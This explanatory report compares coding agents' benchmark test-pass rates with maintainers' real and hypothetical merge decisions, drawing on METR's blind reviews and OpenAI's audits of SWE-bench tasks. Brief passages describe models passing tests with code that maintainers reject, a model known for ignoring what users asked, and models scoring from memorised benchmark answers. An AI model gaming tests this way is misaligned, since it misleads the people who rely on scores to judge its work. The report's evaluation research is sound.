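# Acceptance of AI-written code in real projects compared with benchmark scores

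## What are merge rates, reverts and benchmark scores?

Merge rates, reverts and benchmark scores are measures of how well AI systems write software. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of programming tasks on which a system's code passes automatic tests. A merge rate is the share of proposed changes that software projects accept into their code, and a revert is a later change that undoes an accepted one. The systems discussed here are coding agents, which read a body of code, edit files, run commands and submit a change with little human help. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of tasks drawn from the history of real projects, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. But project maintainers judge an agent's code by broader standards than the tests do, and they have to maintain the code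 they accept.

Much of the evidence about that wider standard comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and propose changes to it, called pull requests. According to *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual report on its platform, agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Agents started 110 million pull requests that month, about six times the March number. Rojas (2026) points out in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that the count includes only agents GitHub can detect, so the true share is probably higher. The count is also based on who started each pull request, not who wrote most of its lines. The rounded figures imply that pull requests not attributed to agents grew too, from roughly 90 million in March to perhaps 160 million in September, though undetected agents may account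 for some of that growth.

Projects on GitHub merged 1.3 billion pull requests in the year to 30 September, about 3.5 million a day, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). This figure and the 110 million can't be used to calculate a merge rate for agents, because the 110 million counts pull requests agents opened in a single month, while the 1.3 billion counts everyone's merged pull requests over a year. Neither figure measures the quality or usefulness of the software, as EconoTimes notes.

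### From issue to merge, and sometimes back

One example is a bug in Sphinx, a program that builds documentation for Python software. A user reported that an extension did not properly format a section headed "Other Parameters" when a particular setting was on. On GitHub, such a report is an *issue*, a ticket for tracking a bug, a request or some other piece of work. The project's *repository* holds its code and other files, along with the history of changes to them.

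To fix the bug, a person or agent first makes a separate place to work. An outsider usually makes a *fork*, a personal copy of the whole repository, while a team member can create a *branch*, a parallel line of work inside the shared repository. GitHub's *Pull requests* associates forks with open-source projects, whose code anyone may read, and branches with small teams and organizations that work in private. The person or agent then edits the files and saves the edits in steps called *commits*. Together, the edits make up a *patch*, a list of lines to remove and add.

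Next the author opens a pull request, which is a request to merge the patch into the project's main code. Automatic checks run the project's tests, do a trial build of the software and may also scan for security flaws. Programmers call this continuous integration, or CI. *Maintainers*, the people with authority to accept or refuse changes, read the patch line by line and comment on it, and the author can revise it in response. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes this process as a conversation about a set of changes. Some projects also disable the merge button until the pull request meets certain requirements. Microsoft's training page *What are pull requests?* lists one approving review and a full set of passing checks as common ones.

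If the maintainers are satisfied, one of them merges the change into the main code. They may instead close the pull request without merging it, or leave it open without deciding. The merge rate therefore depends on whether open pull requests are counted. Suppose an agent opens 100 pull requests, of which maintainers merge 60, close 20 and leave 20 open. The merge rate is 60% if the open ones are counted and 75% if they are not. Both figures are correct, but using one for agents and the other for humans makes the comparison misleading.

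A merged change may not reach users immediately. *Deployment* puts new code into service, for instance on a company's servers, while a program like Sphinx reaches users through a published release that they install. Problems often appear only then. Anyone with write permission can respond with a *revert*, which on GitHub is a new pull request that undoes the original merge (GitHub, *Reverting a pull request*). Researchers can count reverts easily because they leave an explicit record, but this count misses some failures. A maintainer who finds a fault in merged code can also fix it with another change, in which case the faulty patch is recorded as merged and never reverted.

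### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench, the most influential benchmark of this kind, tests models on tasks taken from such pull requests. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after applying the human author's fix, and discarded any candidate in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks, of which the best model they tried in 2023 solved 1.96%. A later subset, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 tasks that human annotators screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the annotators thought an experienced engineer could complete around 90%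 of these tasks in under an hour.

For each task, the agent receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix. It does not see the *golden patch*, which is the human-written change that the project merged, or the tests that came with it. A program then applies the agent's patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed because of the bug and should pass once it is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests passed before the patch and should still pass, which checks that the patch hasn't broken something else. A typical task in the original benchmark has about 51 pass-to-pass tests. A task counts as solved only if the patch passes every test in both groups. The benchmark score, or *test-pass rate*, is the percentage of tasks solved.

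The Sphinx bug is one of the tasks, and it shows the method working well. A model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained edited the right function, but wrote the new code as though the relevant setting were always on. A hidden test that builds the documentation with the setting off exposed the mistake, which a hurried reviewer could easily have missed. The test also applies the same standard to every agent that attempts the task, at almost no cost, which a panel of reviewers cannot do.

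The tests' omissions are harder to notice, because a passing patch looks finished. Brand and Denain note that SWE-bench Verified runs only the tests in files that the original contributor's test changes touched, so a patch can break something in another part of the project and still pass. The tests also don't check how well the code is written. Jimenez and colleagues saw models produce primitive Python that didn't use the repository's existing helper code and did little to follow the project's style. They warned that tests alone could not guarantee reliable performance, since model-written code was often less thorough, efficient or readable than human code. Neither these weaknesses nor changes far beyond what the issue required affect the test result, but they matter a good deal to a maintainer, who will have to read and alter the code for years.

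Tests can also reject sensible code. An agent may restructure code well but fail because it renamed a method that the hidden tests call. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives this risk as the reason for telling models not to change the tests.

SWE-bench also leaves out unwanted changes, and better tests could not fix this. Every task comes from a pull request that maintainers merged, so someone had already decided that the problem was real and that the project wanted a fix. In real repositories, an agent can write a flawless feature that the maintainers do not want.

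### Four meanings of acceptance

People who write about AI and programming use "acceptance" to mean four different events, and the figures for these events are not comparable.

The lightest form of acceptance is keeping a suggestion in an editor. A completion tool proposes the next few lines, and the programmer presses a key to keep them. The decision takes a second and involves nobody else, and the programmer may delete the lines a minute later.

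Researchers can also measure hypothetical approval by asking reviewers whether they would merge a patch. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, maintainers of three projects judged AI agents' patches in private copies of their own repositories, so nothing reached the real code. This method lets researchers choose which patches the reviewers see and conceal whether a human or an AI wrote them. But reviewers who will never have to maintain the code may be more lenient or stricter than usual, and it is hard to know which.

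A real merge removes that doubt because the project takes on the code and its consequences. But a maintainer's decision to merge code also depends on other factors, including whether anyone had time to review it.

The strictest meaning of acceptance is that maintainers merge the code and nobody soon has to undo or rewrite it. This comes closest to what maintainers want from a contribution, but it also needs careful interpretation. Code can survive for years because it is good or because nobody looks at that part of the program.

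From here on, *approval rate* is the share of patches that reviewers in a study say they would merge, and *merge rate* is the share of real pull requests that projects did merge. *Code survival* is how long merged lines stay unmodified. The rest of this report leaves out accepted editor suggestions because they concern a few lines written while a programmer watches, whereas an agent submits a finished change.

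### From passing tests to useful code

These pieces fit together in a short formula. Count an agent's patch as useful if it passes the tests, a maintainer accepts it, and it then lasts. The probability of all three is

P(useful) = P(passes tests) × P(accepted | passes) × P(lasts | accepted)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The middle term, for example, is the chance of acceptance among patches that have already passed the tests. The last term likewise applies to patches that have come through both earlier steps.

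Some invented numbers show how it behaves. Let an agent pass the tests on 70% of tasks, let maintainers accept 60% of the passing patches, and let 95% of the accepted ones last. Then

0.70 × 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.40

to two decimal places. Out of 1,000 tasks, 700 patches pass, 420 of those win acceptance and 399 last. The benchmark reports 70%, while the project gets about 40%. Now suppose that the next agent passes the tests every time and nothing else changes. The result rises only to 0.57, since the two later terms set a ceiling that no benchmark score can lift. Of course a better agent may well write more acceptable code too, in which case the middle term rises along with the first. Whether it does is a question for evidence, and the benchmark score by itself cannot answer it.

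The formula as it stands assumes that every patch which fails the tests is useless. That is a little unfair to the agents, as the renamed method shows. A complete version adds the patches that fail but that a maintainer would take anyway:

P(fails tests) × P(accepted | fails) × P(lasts | accepted)

The last term covers patches that failed the tests but were accepted anyway. It is usually left out, and there is little data on its size. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. At that rate, the term in the invented example is 0.30 × 0.037 × 0.95, or about 0.01, which raises the total from 0.40 to 0.41. But with only one case in 27, a standard 95% confidence interval extends to about 19%, which would make the term about 0.05. The term could also be larger on other benchmarks.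 OpenAI judges about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro to be broken, some because the tests require details that the instructions don't mention.

SWE-bench treats an agent's patch as final, and METR gave agents no chance to respond to reviewers, whereas a human contributor would normally read the comments and try again. Acceptance rates from such studies therefore describe first drafts. A patch that needs one more round of work counts as a failure, even if it has saved the maintainer hours of work.

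The second is that the terms have to describe the same patches. Multiplying a SWE-bench pass rate by a GitHub merge rate does not give the useful share, because the two rates come from different populations. On GitHub, people decide which jobs to give an agent, and they can discard a bad result before anyone else sees it or improve a mediocre one by hand before the merge. The pull requests there are therefore not a random sample of the work that agents could have attempted, a distortion known as a *selection effect*. It can make an agent look better than it is if people hand over only easy work, or worse if strangers use it to flood a project with changes that nobody requested.

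## Would maintainers accept the patches that pass a benchmark's tests?

Researchers can avoid this mismatch by having maintainers review the same patches that a benchmark has graded. METR did this in a March 2026 study and found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. All of the patches came from models released between June 2024 and September 2025, so the finding describes agents now more than a year old.

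### How the reviews worked

The patches came from existing runs by Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on many benchmarks. Five models wrote them: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-5. METR focused on Anthropic's models because they had led SWE-bench Verified for most of its history.

Four active maintainers reviewed the patches. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on Sphinx, and one on the Python testing tool pytest. METR recruited them by cold email and paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. Their three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The models passed the tests about as often on these 95 as on the full set, so the sample does not seem unusually easy or hard.

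The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches. METR's counts for each model add up to 265 patches that had passed the tests, ranging from 30 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 63 by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The other 31 are apparently failing patches that the researchers included to check whether valid work can fail the tests. Outside that check, the researchers assumed that maintainers would have rejected every failing patch. This slightly understates how many of the agents' patches maintainers would accept, but correcting for the share of failing patches that the check found to be valid made little difference to the results.

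Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, using each project's code as it stood before the fix. For each patch, a maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written a patch, but they may sometimes have guessed, since AI-written code has recognisable patterns and the human patches are in each project's public history.

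The maintainers also saw several models' patches for the same issue, which could have made them stricter or more lenient over time. METR found no sign of this. The chance of approval changed by an estimated 1.6 percentage points from one round of reviews to the next, with a standard error (the typical size of a random error in the estimate) of 3.7 points.

In some ways these reviews were easier to pass than ordinary ones. METR deleted stray debugging files from the patches and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because nobody had set up the agents to write proper ones. It is harder to tell how the lack of continuous integration affected the reviews. Continuous integration could not run on the old code, so the maintainers had no automatic checks of style or behaviour and knew only that the patches had passed a set of tests. In a live project, an agent could have read a failed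 style check and fixed the problem before any human looked at the patch.

### Correcting for inconsistent reviewers

Maintainers disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own past decisions. To measure this, METR mixed the AI patches with 47 golden patches, which are human-written changes the projects had already merged. The maintainers approved only 68% of the golden patches. They estimated that the average golden patch was about 90% of the way to mergeable, and that about 85% of golden patches were at least 80% of the way there.

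This 68% is the *golden baseline*. METR treats it as the score that sound work would get from these reviewers, and divides each model's approval rate by it:

corrected approval rate = raw approval rate ÷ golden baseline

If maintainers approve 34% of a model's patches, for example, the corrected rate is 0.34 ÷ 0.68, or 50%.

The correction rests on the assumption that the reviewers' inconsistency affects AI and human patches alike. A little algebra shows what that requires. Suppose that a share q of the AI patches is truly fit to merge, and that maintainers approve a fit patch with probability g and an unfit one with probability f. The share they approve is then

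a = gq + f(1 − q)

The formula above, q = a ÷ g, assumes that f is zero. But reviewers who sometimes reject good work probably also approve some bad work. If f were 10%, the 34% approval rate would mean that only (0.34 − 0.10) ÷ (0.68 − 0.10), or 41%, of the patches were fit to merge. The correction could also be too small if the maintainers recognised some golden patches and approved them for that reason, because the true baseline would then be below 68%.

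METR's main chart shows golden patches at 100% because their approval rate is the baseline, and the chart divides it by itself. Maintainers approved 68% of them. All golden patches also pass the benchmark's tests, but the 100% on the chart does not measure that. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) reports both the test result and the approval rate.

The average approval rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test-pass rate before the correction and 24.2 points below it after, with a standard error of 2.7 on the corrected gap. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' patches passed the tests, while maintainers approved about 23%, or 33% after the correction. Maintainers therefore approved about 39% of the patches that passed, or 58% after the correction, which is the middle term of the formula for useful code, P(accepted | passes), for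 these models. On these averages, a little over 40% of passing patches would fail review after the correction, slightly fewer than the "roughly half" in METR's summary.

The baseline estimate comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error margins leave out the resulting uncertainty. A standard 95% interval for the baseline runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the corrected gap between 16 and 29 points. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that it exists, because the baseline would have to be as low as 39% to close it completely.

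The same maintainers approved 68% of the human patches and about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the same tests. Simon Ritter, deputy chief technical officer at the software company Azul, told LeadDev that good or bad code style comes down to the maintainer's opinion. That is partly true, and it is why the golden baseline exists, but taste would explain the gap between human and AI patches only if maintainers disliked something particular to AI code. Some of the rejected patches also needed more than finishing touches. When METR counted a patch as good enough if a maintainer put it more than 80% of the way to mergeable, scores were again only about half of the test-pass rates.

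A better objection is that the comparison favored the human patches, because developers had usually revised them in response to comments, while the agents' patches were first drafts. Correcting for noise does not remove this difference. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and thinks it likely that better prompting would fix many of the faults. It is unknown how many of the agents' patches maintainers would have accepted after one round of comments.

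### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

The maintainers sorted their main reasons for rejecting patches into three groups. A *core functionality* failure means the patch does not correctly resolve the issue or has bugs. A patch that *breaks other code* damages something unrelated to the issue. *Code quality* covers the rest, such as code that is verbose or does not follow the project's conventions. Quality problems are the least serious, since the program still works.

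METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, describes a patch that worked but was of poor quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to write a function for stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, that truncates text by counting the characters a reader sees, so that an emoji made from several codes counts as one. Its function worked, and the human author's 26 test cases were thorough enough to make that fairly certain. But the agent wrote its own code to count the characters when the library already had a function for it, added redundant input checks, and didn't include adequate tests or documentation. The researchers estimated that a human would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

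Another task from the 2025 study illustrates a core functionality failure. Hypothesis is a Python library that generates data for tests, and a user wanted it to accept type aliases, which are alternative names for types of data. The agent's code looked up the type behind the alias and generated data for that. This works in simple cases, but Hypothesis also lets users register their own recipe for generating data for a type, and the agent's code ignored any recipe registered for an alias. The human fix checked for one first. In this case, two of the ten tests caught the fault. If the human author hadn't written those two, the patch would have passed despite the bug.

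*SWE-Gate* (2026), a benchmark built around reviewers' requirements, includes a change to Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. The change was meant to let users control how the library outputs extra fields. A patch can do this and pass the functional test, yet damage existing behaviour by breaking the compatibility that the project's reviewers had insisted on.

The mix of faults changed from one model to the next. Test-pass and approval rates both rose a good deal from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but METR's maintainers also found more failures of core functionality among the passing patches. This may be because the newer model passed the tests on harder issues, where a partial fix is easier to write than a complete one.

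The approval rate hardly changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, but the patches improved because many that would previously have failed the tests now passed and fell short only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models, although it passed the tests on about as many tasks as Claude 4 Opus (61 against 60).

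### Did approval rise more slowly than test scores?

If agents were learning to pass tests without learning to write acceptable code, approval rates would fall further behind with each new model. METR looked for this by drawing a straight line through the five models' scores by release date, once for the tests and once for the maintainers. Corrected approval rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test-pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. That falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the estimate changes a great deal with the choice of data:

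| Data | Average gap, in points (standard error) | How much more slowly approval rose, in points a year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, corrected | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, raw | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Leading models only, corrected | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only, corrected | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only, corrected | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
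| pytest only, corrected | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The average gap is large in every row, but the trend varies widely from row to row. The "Leading models" row leaves out GPT-5, which was not the best on the benchmark when it came out, and removing that one model cuts the trend estimate by more than half. In scikit-learn the trend reverses, meaning that approval rose faster than the test-pass rate. The gap also depends a lot on the project, or perhaps on the reviewer. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it is unclear whether pytest has unusually demanding standards or just had an unusually demanding reviewer.

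Even if the 9.6-point difference were reliable, it would not show that passing patches were becoming less acceptable. METR's raw and corrected figures together imply that test-pass rates rose by about 28 points a year and corrected approval by about 18. If maintainers had approved the same 58% of passing patches throughout, approval would have risen by about 16 points a year (58% of 28), which is 12 points slower than the test-pass rate. The measured difference is a little smaller, so these data are compatible with an acceptance rate among passing patches that stayed constant, or even improved slightly, while the gap in percentage points grew.

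METR also expressed both standards as a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes by the tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. For GPT-5 the figures were 39 minutes and 2 minutes. These estimates are rough and depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve, because most SWE-bench Verified tasks take an engineer less than an hour and the benchmark records their length only in broad bands, such as 15 minutes to an hour. The range for the difference in doubling times ran from −158 months to 2 months, too wide to support any conclusion about the trend.

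The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a much stronger conclusion from the same approval rates, that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. The author compared three descriptions of the data: a steady upward slope, a single step up in late 2024 with no change before or after it, and a flat line for the whole period. To test each description, the author left out one model at a time, fitted the description to the other four and scored its prediction for the missing one. The Brier score, an average of squared errors where lower is better, was 0.0129 for the slope, 0.0117 for the step and 0.0100 for the flat line.

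These scores differ very little. Their square roots, which give the typical size of an error, are about 11, 11 and 10 percentage points. Each model's corrected approval rate also has a sampling error of about six points, because it is based on only 95 tasks.

The test also puts a slope at a disadvantage. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, eight months before the next model in the study, and the other four came out within about seven months of one another. When the test leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the slope has to be estimated from those seven months and extended eight months back, which magnifies any error in it. With release dates spaced like these and a sampling error of six points, a flat line would on average do better on the test even if approval were really rising by 11 points a year.

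Taken literally, the winning description, a flat line for the whole period, means no progress from Claude 3.5 Sonnet onwards. That contradicts both the step that Entropic Thoughts saw in the same chart and the sharp rise that METR reported between the first two models. The sample mixes Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet models with its larger Opus and a model from another company, so differences between product lines blur any trend over time. The data end in September 2025, but the post's claim extends to March 2026. Entropic Thoughts accepts in a postscript that newer models may have brought another step up, and says that nobody had measured their merge rates as carefully.

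### Harder tasks in the 2025 study

SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of small repairs. The golden patches in the March 2026 sample changed about 17 lines on average, whereas the pull requests in the 2025 study averaged more than 500. That study used 18 issues, 15 from stdlib-js and three from Hypothesis. Each had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR ran the study to try to explain a surprising result from an earlier trial of its own, in which experienced developers took about 20% longer with AI tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later trial gave no reliable answer because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

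Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues using a basic set of tools, without seeing the tests. It passed the human authors' tests 38% of the time. METR's own staff then examined one attempt for each of 15 issues, and judged that none was ready to merge. They excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub. Every attempt had at least three of the five kinds of fault they were looking for:

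| Fault | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Faults outside core functionality were about as common in the passing attempts as in the failing ones. Only four attempts passed, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that passing the tests was a poor guide to whether the rest of the work was done well. The most common fault overall was a lack of tests, the only thing the maintainers in the 2026 study had instructions to ignore. That study would probably have found a wider gap if the maintainers had counted missing tests.

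Rejected work can still be useful. None of the 15 passing attempts was mergeable as submitted, but the METR reviewers estimated that a human would need 26 minutes on average to make one mergeable, about a third of the time the original developers spent on the whole task. This is a rough guess by people who don't maintain the projects, and it leaves out the time needed to read the agent's code and find the faults.

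The two studies are compatible, although one found no mergeable patches and the other found many. The 2026 results imply a raw approval rate of 39% for passing attempts, and at that rate all four passing attempts in the 2025 study would be rejected about one time in seven. The 2025 study also used longer tasks, which gave the agent more chances to go wrong, and both of its projects have unusually strict standards. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *METR Research Update* raised the further concern that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was perhaps the most notorious model for ignoring what users wanted when it wrote code. The 2026 study is better evidence because it used real maintainers, hid the source of the patches, covered five models and measured how often the reviewers rejected sound work.

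### What is known about newer models

No one appears to have repeated the blind reviews with a model released after Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is a serious gap in the evidence because models have changed a lot since then. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported fast progress. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* noted at the time of the maintainer study that much of the excitement about coding agents was already about models the study had not covered.

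The closest evidence on recent models comes from real merges. In June 2026 a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared the pull requests of 297 of these users before, during and after the ban with those of 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5. A change that appears only among the Fable 5 users probably comes from the model. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Across five other upgrades in 2026, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2).

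A merge in Hua's data mostly shows that the developer who had used the agent was satisfied with the result. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The median pull request took less than half an hour to merge. Acceptance didn't rise with scores in this data, but for these reasons that result isn't simply a stronger form of METR's finding.

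The merge rate also had little room to rise, because developers who were about to switch already merged about 95% of their pull requests in the week before each upgrade. Hua found no significant change in measures with more room to rise either, including the share merged within an hour and the merge rate among developers who had some unmerged work. Hua favors the explanation that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. If so, the study provides little evidence about how a maintainer would judge the newer model's work on a harder task.

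Some newer benchmarks are designed to score patches against reviewers' standards, and their results suggest that the gap remains. The AI company Cognition based FrontierCode on maintainers' criteria, and the best model scored 13.4% on the benchmark's hardest part in June 2026, according to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026). *SWE-Gate* likewise found many patches that passed functional tests but broke reviewers' requirements. However, both sets of scores come from criteria fixed in advance, not from maintainers' decisions to accept or reject patches.

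Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, has a more favourable impression. He estimates that about 80% of the pull requests SwiftTerm receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that AI-written fixes went from being flatly wrong to being in the right area within about a year. This is one person's experience with one project, and people had usually chosen which fixes to send. A fix in the right area may also need more work before it can be merged. Still, his account fits the pattern among the later models METR tested, whose patches more often solved the problem but fell short on quality.

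Joel Becker, a co-author of the maintainer study, expects such shortfalls to be temporary. According to The Decoder, he thinks even a tenfold gap closes quickly when capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, going from Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 8-minute horizon by maintainers' standards to its 50-minute horizon by tests would take about 2.6 doublings, or 8 to 16 months. This assumes that the horizon by maintainers' standards grows as fast as the horizon by tests, which the 2026 data could not settle. Even then, maintainers would be accepting work of the length that passed the tests in September 2025, while models would be passing tests on longer tasks.

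## Why do automatic tests miss what reviewers reject, and can a benchmark check for it?

A benchmark's result for a patch can differ from a maintainer's decision for two reasons. The maintainer may care about something the tests don't measure, such as whether the code duplicates a helper function the project already has. The tests may also give the wrong result on whether the code works. Better tests would fix the second problem, but no test of a program's behaviour will detect a duplicated function.

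### Loose tests and strict tests

Tests that are too loose raise a benchmark score by passing wrong patches. The faulty Hypothesis patch, for example, would have passed if there had been two fewer tests. Tests that are too strict lower the score by failing valid patches, as in the case of the renamed method.

The size of each effect depends on how good the agent is. Let s be the share of tasks on which the agent's patch really works, u the chance that a wrong patch passes, and v the chance that a working patch fails. Then

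score = s(1 − v) + (1 − s)u

Suppose the tests pass 10% of wrong patches and fail 10% of working ones. An agent that correctly solves 20% of the tasks then scores 26%, and one that solves 80% scores 74%. The tests overstate the weaker agent's result by six points and understate the stronger one's by six, so a real difference of 60 points appears as 48. As agents improve, they submit fewer wrong patches that loose tests could pass and more working patches that strict tests could fail. Tests that overstated what models could do in 2023 may therefore understate it now.

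### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations of the models or flaws in the benchmark. The company had created the benchmark in 2024 with 500 tasks selected from 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, each of which three engineers had reviewed.

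OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The tests required a particular implementation in 35.5% of the tasks and checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention in 18.8%, while 5.1% had other problems.

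One of the faulty tasks comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user wanted its diagram generator to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The human author wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name, but the task description never mentions it. If an agent solves the problem with a function of any other name, the import fails and none of the tests in that file run.

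A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, has tests that cover more than the task description. The original pull request fixed three separate issues with one function, but the description includes only one. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are likely to be common. OpenAI found 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. If the rest are fair, an agent that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. Tasks with loose tests would rarely have entered the sample, because they are easy to pass, so the audit doesn't show how many wrong patches SWE-bench Verified accepts.

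METR's maintainers, by contrast, found only one issue in 27 where the tests had failed a valid patch. But OpenAI counted tasks on which a correct patch could fail, while METR counted failing patches that were good enough to merge, and most failing patches are wrong. METR's sample also contained no tasks from pylint or SymPy.

OpenAI had some reason to want a different benchmark, because Anthropic's models had led this one for most of its history. But the company was criticising its own dataset, and anyone can check the pylint and SymPy examples in the projects' public records.

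### Answers in the training data

Models have since scored well above 84%. CodingFleet, which collects benchmark results, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6% and Claude Fable 5 at 93.9%. If OpenAI's engineers were right about the 82 tasks, Fable 5 must have passed at least 50 of them. A good programmer might guess some of the missing requirements from the project's conventions. A model can also pass because it saw the answer in training, which is called *contamination*.

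Contamination raises scores, and OpenAI first noticed it in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the task description doesn't mention. The model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from around Django 4.1, and its solution included it.

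To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark, with up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions in detail. Gemini 3 Flash recited a task's description and exact fix when given only the task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the file, the function and the wording of a code comment. Because GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks, and staff read the published examples.

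This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI found signs that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but didn't estimate how many points this added to their scores. The effects of contamination and strict tests can also offset each other. A model with no memory of the pylint fix would probably fail that task unfairly, while one that remembered the function's name could pass it unfairly. A benchmark with both faults might therefore produce a score that is about right, though nobody could tell this from the score alone.

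### The same problems in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark made by Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations. The public part of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Contamination seemed rarer than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

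OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken comes from a later audit. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

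This audit could find loose tests as well as strict ones because it did not start from the tasks that a model had failed. The engineers named loose tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Perhaps loose tests are harder to spot, since the reviewer has to imagine a wrong patch that would pass.

Subtracting the loosely tested tasks from each total leaves 23% to 25% of the benchmark with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions, faults that mostly make tasks harder to pass. An agent that failed all of these tasks and passed the rest would score about 75% to 77%. The best model had already scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of the faulty tasks by inference, luck or memory.

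Most of the faults found in the two audits could therefore make models look worse than they are, so the last 10% or 20% of failures on a benchmark may not reflect real limits of the models. However, repairing the tests would not close the gap between benchmark scores and what maintainers accept.

### How FrontierCode grades a patch

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, designed FrontierCode to grade directly whether code is good enough to merge. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers drew from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The agent gets the project's rules on testing and style, and a description about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. It has to work out the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

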